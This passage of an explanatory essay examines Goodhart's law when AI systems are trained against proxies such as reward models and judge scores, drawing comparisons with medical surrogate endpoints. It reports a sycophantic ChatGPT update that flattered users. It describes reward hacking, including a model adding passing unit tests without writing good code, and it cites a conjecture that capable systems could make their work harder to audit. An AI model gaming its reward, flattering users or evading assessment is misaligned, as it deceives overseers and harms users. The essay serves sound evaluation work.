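| Three deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the chatbot, which scored 54.5. Another reward model, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, raised the chatbot's score to 60.2.

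Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained chatbot's score is about +0.72, but that positive result depends entirely on the three models that the researchers had spoiled on purpose. Among the other 14, the correlation is about −0.72, while the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-n results is about +0.66. A developer who chose a reward model by benchmark score would therefore have done fairly well at selecting answers but badly at training a chatbot.

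The negative figure comes mostly from the gap between matched and mismatched reward models. Among the nine that matched, the benchmark score made almost no difference. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the base model they were built on. A bias like this could reverse a comparison in Schultzberg's example if only one version of a product used the judge's own base model.

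*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but training also depends on how much higher it is. If a reward model gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500, it has ranked them correctly, but training on those scores will barely move the chatbot towards the good one. The researchers prove that training is slow when the scores of a chatbot's likely answers vary little (low "reward variance"), however accurate the reward model is.

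Razin and colleagues tested this on a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the source of true scores. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them very similar scores, and it improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training data, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true score was 0.83. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on a standard set of answers and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the one they built to make the point, so the negative correlation should not be taken as typical.

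Accuracy matters more as training continues. Chatbots trained with the less accurate reward models improved quickly, but their true scores levelled off sooner and could then fall. In best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Accuracy can therefore be a valid measure of a reward model for selection but not for training. Similarly, HDL cholesterol is not valid for judging CETP inhibitors, even though it is valid for predicting risk.

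In both studies, the benchmark score or accuracy failed to predict the results of training even though the researchers had not tuned their reward models to raise it, so it was the wrong measure for that purpose from the start. Malik and colleagues also saw signs of a failure under optimization. Scores on the older RewardBench agreed less well with scores on the new benchmark among public reward models than among the researchers' own, possibly because outside developers had tuned their models to the older test.

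### A ChatGPT update that testers liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after its usual signals had looked good. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update based on the other results.

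The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case shows a limit of Schultzberg's method, which treats the A/B test result as the true outcome. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model over a short period, which is only a proxy for whether it was good for them. Even if the offline evaluations had predicted the A/B result perfectly, the company would still have released a harmful update.

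Thumbs-up ratings probably favoured agreeable answers somewhat before OpenAI trained on them. They were still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. Training seems to have turned a mild bias into a serious fault, so this looks mainly like a failure under optimization. OpenAI published no measurements showing how much of the bias existed before training.

### Causal structure and medical risk scores

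In 2025, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argued in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that it matters why a proxy correlates with the goal. They conclude that when a system learns from data without taking the causal structure into account, the proxy it optimizes can diverge from the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a "cascading" structure adapted from earlier work. In ordinary confounding, the proxy and the goal share a cause, and the proxy fails only once the system acts to raise it.

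Medical researchers have begun to use AI predictions as surrogate endpoints, where the same problem can arise. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of heart failure from electrocardiograms taken before and after a treatment, and researchers would count the change in estimated risk as the treatment's effect. The FDA has approved an AI tool, AIM-MASH, for use in trials of a liver disease. This use is safer because the tool reads biopsies, which automates an existing measurement and doesn't require predicting a distant outcome.

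*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* includes a simulation in which two risk scores predict the outcome equally well in untreated patients (R² of 0.51) but give very different estimates of the treatment effect. The outcome depends on two hidden factors, and the treatment improves only one of them. The first score uses a precise measurement of the factor that the treatment changes and a noisy measurement of the other, while the second score uses the reverse. The true effect, calculated from the simulation's equations, is about 0.66. The first score underestimates it by 0.01 and the second by 0.53, which is about four-fifths of the effect.

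Accuracy in untreated patients does not distinguish the two scores. They differ only in whether they reflect the factor the treatment acts on, and a researcher with a new drug may not know which factor that is.

The researchers then tried the approach on electrocardiograms from breast cancer patients in San Francisco, 644 of whom had taken anthracyclines and 195 trastuzumab. Both treatments can cause heart failure. Anthracyclines cause lasting structural damage, while trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway and its harm is thought to be reversible. The AI model had been trained on patients who had taken neither. It predicted heart failure well, with an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that if one patient developed heart failure and another did not, it would give the first a higher score about 85 per cent of the time.

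The uncorrected risk score estimated harm from anthracyclines more accurately than harm from trastuzumab. When the researchers corrected it with the real outcomes of half the patients, the estimates for both treatments were consistent with a conventional analysis. That analysis used patient records rather than a randomized trial, so it is an imperfect standard, and the trastuzumab group was small. If the difference is real, the score failed without anyone optimizing against it. It had been accurate in untreated patients and became less reliable when doctors gave a drug whose harm to the heart may only partly show on an electrocardiogram.

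## What to check before optimizing an AI proxy

The medical failures suggest seven checks for developers who plan to optimize an AI system against a proxy. The checks that take the least effort come first, so a developer can reject a bad proxy before putting much work into it. Each check would have exposed a failure in medicine, or at least given doctors a reason to doubt the marker.

1. Name the goal and the kinds of change that developers will make. The Nottingham researchers had not named death as an outcome of their lorcainide trial, and they put nine deaths against one down to chance.
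2. Ask why the proxy correlates with the goal. HIV lowers the CD4 count and also causes the illness, which was a reason to doubt that interleukin-2 would help patients by raising the count.
3. Change the proxy deliberately, by small amounts and in several different ways, and measure the goal itself. Torcetrapib alone could not show whether HDL cholesterol was a bad target, but a set of different drugs could.
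4. Estimate how well gains in the proxy predict gains in the goal. In breast cancer, a complete response predicted which patients would do well but not which drugs would help.
5. Measure harms that the proxy cannot register. Venetoclax nearly doubled the time to progression or death in myeloma, while deaths also nearly doubled.
6. Optimize harder in stages, with random checks on the goal. In the kidney trial, patients with a higher hematocrit lived longer on either dose, and only the random comparison between doses exposed the harm of the higher one.
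7. Repeat the validation when the method of optimization changes. Progression-free survival predicted survival well in colorectal cancer until newer drugs arrived.

### A judge's score for a support assistant

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and a judge model that marks each reply as correct or incorrect under company policy. The company wants to train the assistant to raise its pass rate. Schultzberg uses a similar example, in which the goal is to solve the problem without a hand-off to a human or a second contact within seven days.

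That definition counts a problem as solved even when the customer gives up and doesn't write again, so the company should also ask a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved. It must decide how to count conversations handed to humans, because a company can raise satisfaction with its assistant by handing over hard cases and frustrated customers (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). If experienced staff read the same conversations and cannot agree on which problems were solved, the company should not go ahead with the plan, because it has nothing to check the judge against.

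The next question is why replies that pass tend to go with solved problems. Accuracy may cause both, but so may easy questions, in which case a higher pass rate need not help anyone. The company can compare replies to questions of similar difficulty. It can also edit replies and see how the judge's verdicts change, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Judges that were very stable when an edit left the relevant quality unchanged (0.945) were much less responsive when a small edit changed it (0.319). If the company's judge passes a reply with the wrong refund deadline as readily as one with the right deadline, it needs a different judge.

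Statistical tests are a poor substitute for thinking about causes. Chen, who compared surrogate metrics in online experiments, also used earnings before the programme began as a deliberately bad surrogate in a job-training experiment with 445 people. When later earnings were known for only a fifth of the participants, the surrogate-based estimate missed 92 per cent of the programme's effect, and a statistical check detected the problem in only 15 per cent of runs.

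For the third check, the company makes several small changes to the assistant that each raise the pass rate, and tests each version on randomly chosen customers. One change gives the assistant better access to customer records, another adds a fact-checking step, and a third makes its style more like that of human staff. If none of the changes leads to more solved problems, the company should abandon the score as a training target. If only the fact-checking step does, the score may still be useful for changes of that kind.

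A real support agent shows why this test matters. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained two versions by reinforcement learning and gave one an extra reward for matching templates of human operators' answers. A judge of that match, calibrated against human ratings, picked the version with the extra reward in 74.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. But in a nine-day randomized trial, that version closed 78.6 per cent of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4 per cent for the other. Reviewers found critical errors in 2.8 per cent of its conversations, compared with 0.9 per cent for the other version.

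The trial does not show that a human style is useless. In offline tests, the accuracy judge flagged 23.5 per cent of the template version's answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 8.6 per cent for the other version. The extra reward may have reduced accuracy, and the two versions' rewards also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would change the style and keep the facts the same.

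Next, the company estimates the trial-level R² from its past changes. Judges' scores sometimes predict real results fairly well. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.668 between an AI evaluator's overall scores for proposed strategies and A/B test results, an R² of about 0.45. But the estimate needs a lot of data. Schultzberg simulated a rule for skipping A/B tests that was meant to keep harmful or useless releases to 5 per cent. The rule missed that target in 20 per cent of simulated histories with 100 past changes to learn from, and in 6 per cent with 400. A company with a few dozen past changes should keep running A/B tests. If the R² is close to zero, there is little reason to train on the score.

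The fifth check covers harms that the judge cannot detect. According to *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), the most damaging failures span several turns, such as when an assistant contradicts an earlier promise or asks for information the customer has already given. A judge that grades single replies will miss these failures, so people have to read whole conversations. Stoianov and colleagues set a limit of 5 per cent for critical errors, and reviewers found a rate of 0.7 per cent in 722 conversation segments. If a smaller company reads 59 random conversations and finds no critical error, it can rule out a rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Training stops if the critical error rate is over the limit, whatever the pass rate.

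The company trains harder only after that, one stage at a time, because a small push can help more than a larger one. When Stoianov and colleagues gave their agent a small bonus for looking up information, the share of flagged answers fell from 32.5 to 26.7 per cent, but doubling the bonus gave 30.7 per cent. After each stage, the company compares random groups of customers on the old and new versions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends that experts label fresh outputs at every release, using a statistic and sampling plan chosen in advance.

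Schultzberg adds random audits, in which the company A/B tests some of the changes that scored well enough to skip testing. Without audits, nobody measures the outcome in the cases where the company relies most on the score. Training should stop at the first stage where the pass rate clearly rises and the share of solved problems does not. Waiting for that share to fall would be a mistake, because an exploit can raise the proxy and leave quality unchanged, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. Dalcetrapib similarly raised HDL cholesterol without reducing cardiovascular events.

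The last check applies if the company has been using the judge to pick the best of several drafts and now wants to train on its verdicts. Reward models that were good at selecting answers were often poor for training, so the company can't rely on its earlier results. It has to repeat the third check, and should also do so if it replaces the judge or the underlying model.

### Choosing a repair

Suppose training raises the pass rate by five points, but the assistant solves no more problems than before. The right repair depends on which of the three explanations for a failed surrogate applies.

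The judge may have been an invalid proxy. If its verdicts did not predict whether problems were solved, even in conversations from before the training, the company should replace it. Automated judges seem especially unreliable on tone. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that automated ratings agreed with human ones 76 to 92 per cent of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60 per cent on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

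If the verdicts did predict solved problems before training, the company may have raised the score in the wrong way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a programming example of causal Goodhart. Careful development produces both correct code and unit tests (small programs that check the code), but an AI model can add passing tests without developing the code carefully. The fix is to work on the cause of good results, which for the support assistant might mean giving it better records or using the score only to choose between drafts.

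The third possibility is that the replies did improve but training also had a harmful side effect, such as making the assistant slower to hand over cases it cannot solve. The company can then keep the judge and constrain the training. Stoianov and colleagues turned errors reviewers had found into automatic checks, and lowered the reward when an answer failed them. An earlier penalty for breaking the service rules had cut the share of flagged answers from 26.7 to 17.2 per cent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set of plausible proxies, so that a flaw in any one is harder to exploit. Penalties work only for harms someone has thought to list, and a set of proxies will not help if they all share the same flaw.

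### Why correlation is a poor alarm

Developers sometimes monitor training by checking whether the proxy still correlates with the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which is about AI models for legal reasoning, calculates a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of trouble.

A talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argued that correlation is the wrong thing to monitor. Its example was the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. When a factory connects another loom, the engine slows, two spinning weights drop and a valve lets in more steam. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, shows that the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand. It doesn't keep the engine's speed constant, as textbooks usually say, because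 the speed still varies a little with the workload. The talk argued that optimization against a surrogate similarly relies on feedback to make improvements in the surrogate correspond to improvements in the target, and that it stops being useful when the two no longer match.

If the judge rewards flattery and training adds the same amount of it to every answer, better answers still get higher scores. Scores stay correlated with quality even though quality has not risen, just as HDL cholesterol would stay correlated with health outcomes if a drug raised everyone's HDL equally without protecting them. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which a treatment raises the surrogate and lowers the outcome for everyone, even though the correlation between the two can be arbitrarily close to 1.

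Correlation can also fall when nothing is wrong, as with the students whose test-taking skills became more alike. If training brings nearly all the answers up to a similar standard, the judge's random errors account for a larger share of the differences in score, even though an extra point of quality still raises the score by a point.

The support company should therefore compare the gain in the pass rate with the gain in solved problems from one stage to the next. *Better Call Reward* includes a second measure, the "regret gap", that is closer to this comparison. It uses the first tenth of training to estimate how many points of proxy reward go with one point of true reward. If the ratio is 2, and the proxy has later risen 10 points and the true reward 3 points since training began, the gap is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. The method assumes that the proxy and the goal moved together at the start, so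 it doesn't suit a proxy that was invalid from the beginning.

### Testing healthcare models in stages

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose a procedure for medical chatbots that they liken to the phases of clinical trials. Developers first list how a benchmark differs from real use. They then test the differences they can study from conversations alone, such as how patients phrase questions. They test assumptions about what people do with the answers last, because this requires behavioural studies or randomized trials.

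The main example is a trial in which members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario.

| Test | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Doctors' questions, one complete prompt | 95% |
| Patients' questions, one prompt | 83% |
| Patients' questions, several turns | 64% |
| Real users in the randomized trial | 34% |

A better benchmark could reveal the first 31 points of the drop. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to how people use the answers, which no benchmark can measure. The people with an AI model did no better than those without one.

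This split comes from a single study, and it is rough because the last 30 points are what was left over and may include other differences between the trial and the tests. But another of their cases points the same way. AI assistance led health workers to reconsider their diagnoses, and they had a higher opinion of the notes it helped them write, but they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

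### Where AI differs from drugs

The procedure depends on measuring the goal. Medical researchers can count deaths, but many AI goals have no agreed measure. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference talk by Zachary Lipton about software that turns recordings of medical visits into notes. His team has no reference answer to compare the notes with, and its list of criteria grows as customers complain. At the same conference, a speaker from Netflix described linking judges' scores to short-term engagement and long-term retention. This is better than simply trusting the judges, but retention is still only a proxy for whether people are glad they watched. For goals like these, a company can complete all seven checks and learn only that one proxy predicts another.

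AI developers can work much faster than drug developers. Stoianov and colleagues compared five versions of a support system on 19,118 customers in nine days, whereas ILLUMINATE took a year and a half to test one drug. A software company can also withdraw a bad version within hours. It has little excuse for skipping the third and fourth checks, which took decades in medicine.

The most worrying difference is that training searches for ways to raise the score. It reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes, whereas torcetrapib did not change during its trial to raise HDL cholesterol further. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. A safe result under weak optimization is therefore less reassuring than a safe result at a low dose of a drug. *Reward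 Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a sufficiently capable system would also produce work that is harder to assess. If that happened, the audits in the sixth check would become less reliable just as the company came to depend on them.

Trials also don't help with some harms. To rule out a disaster that happens once in a million conversations, a company would need about three million conversations without one, and for some disasters a single case is too many. Other harms take years to appear. Raman and colleagues accept that some outcomes will need proxies for this reason, which brings back the problem of relying on a proxy. In such cases developers have to limit what the system can do, because they cannot wait to measure the result.

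### Are causal errors easy to avoid in AI?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI. He thought that most AI systems did not act in settings where the problem could arise, and that the errors were "easily avoided" in those that did. Developers could select among existing options without changing them, or use statistics to check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy.

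Manheim disagreed a few months later in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. He expected causal mistakes to appear when developers fully deployed AI systems rather than in earlier tests, because test environments are simple and humans usually choose which actions a system can take. He doubted that statistics would solve the problem. Even randomized trials can miss how causes interact unless researchers test every combination, and ten yes-or-no changes have 1,024 combinations. He also didn't think telling a system to minimize its impact would help, since it would predict that impact with the same faulty causal model.

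Later evidence supports parts of both views. Garrabrant was right that selection avoids causal errors, and inexpensive A/B tests make many of these errors easier to find than he or Manheim suggested. But AI agents now deal directly with customers, and the unit-test case is the kind of example Garrabrant could not think of. One calibrated judge rated the template-matching agent higher, but it did worse with real customers.

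Manheim's prediction fits the healthcare trial, where about half of the shortfall appeared only with real users, and the sycophantic ChatGPT update, which passed OpenAI's usual tests. But he was too pessimistic about testing. The accuracy judge flagged the template-matching agent's unsupported claims before any customer saw them, and researchers have produced many reward-model failures in the laboratory. Several of these cases also fall outside his narrow definition of causal Goodhart, because nobody's action changed the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

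"Easily avoided" now seems right only for developers who use a score just to select. Training on a score removes that protection, and most companies that build chatbots train on scores.
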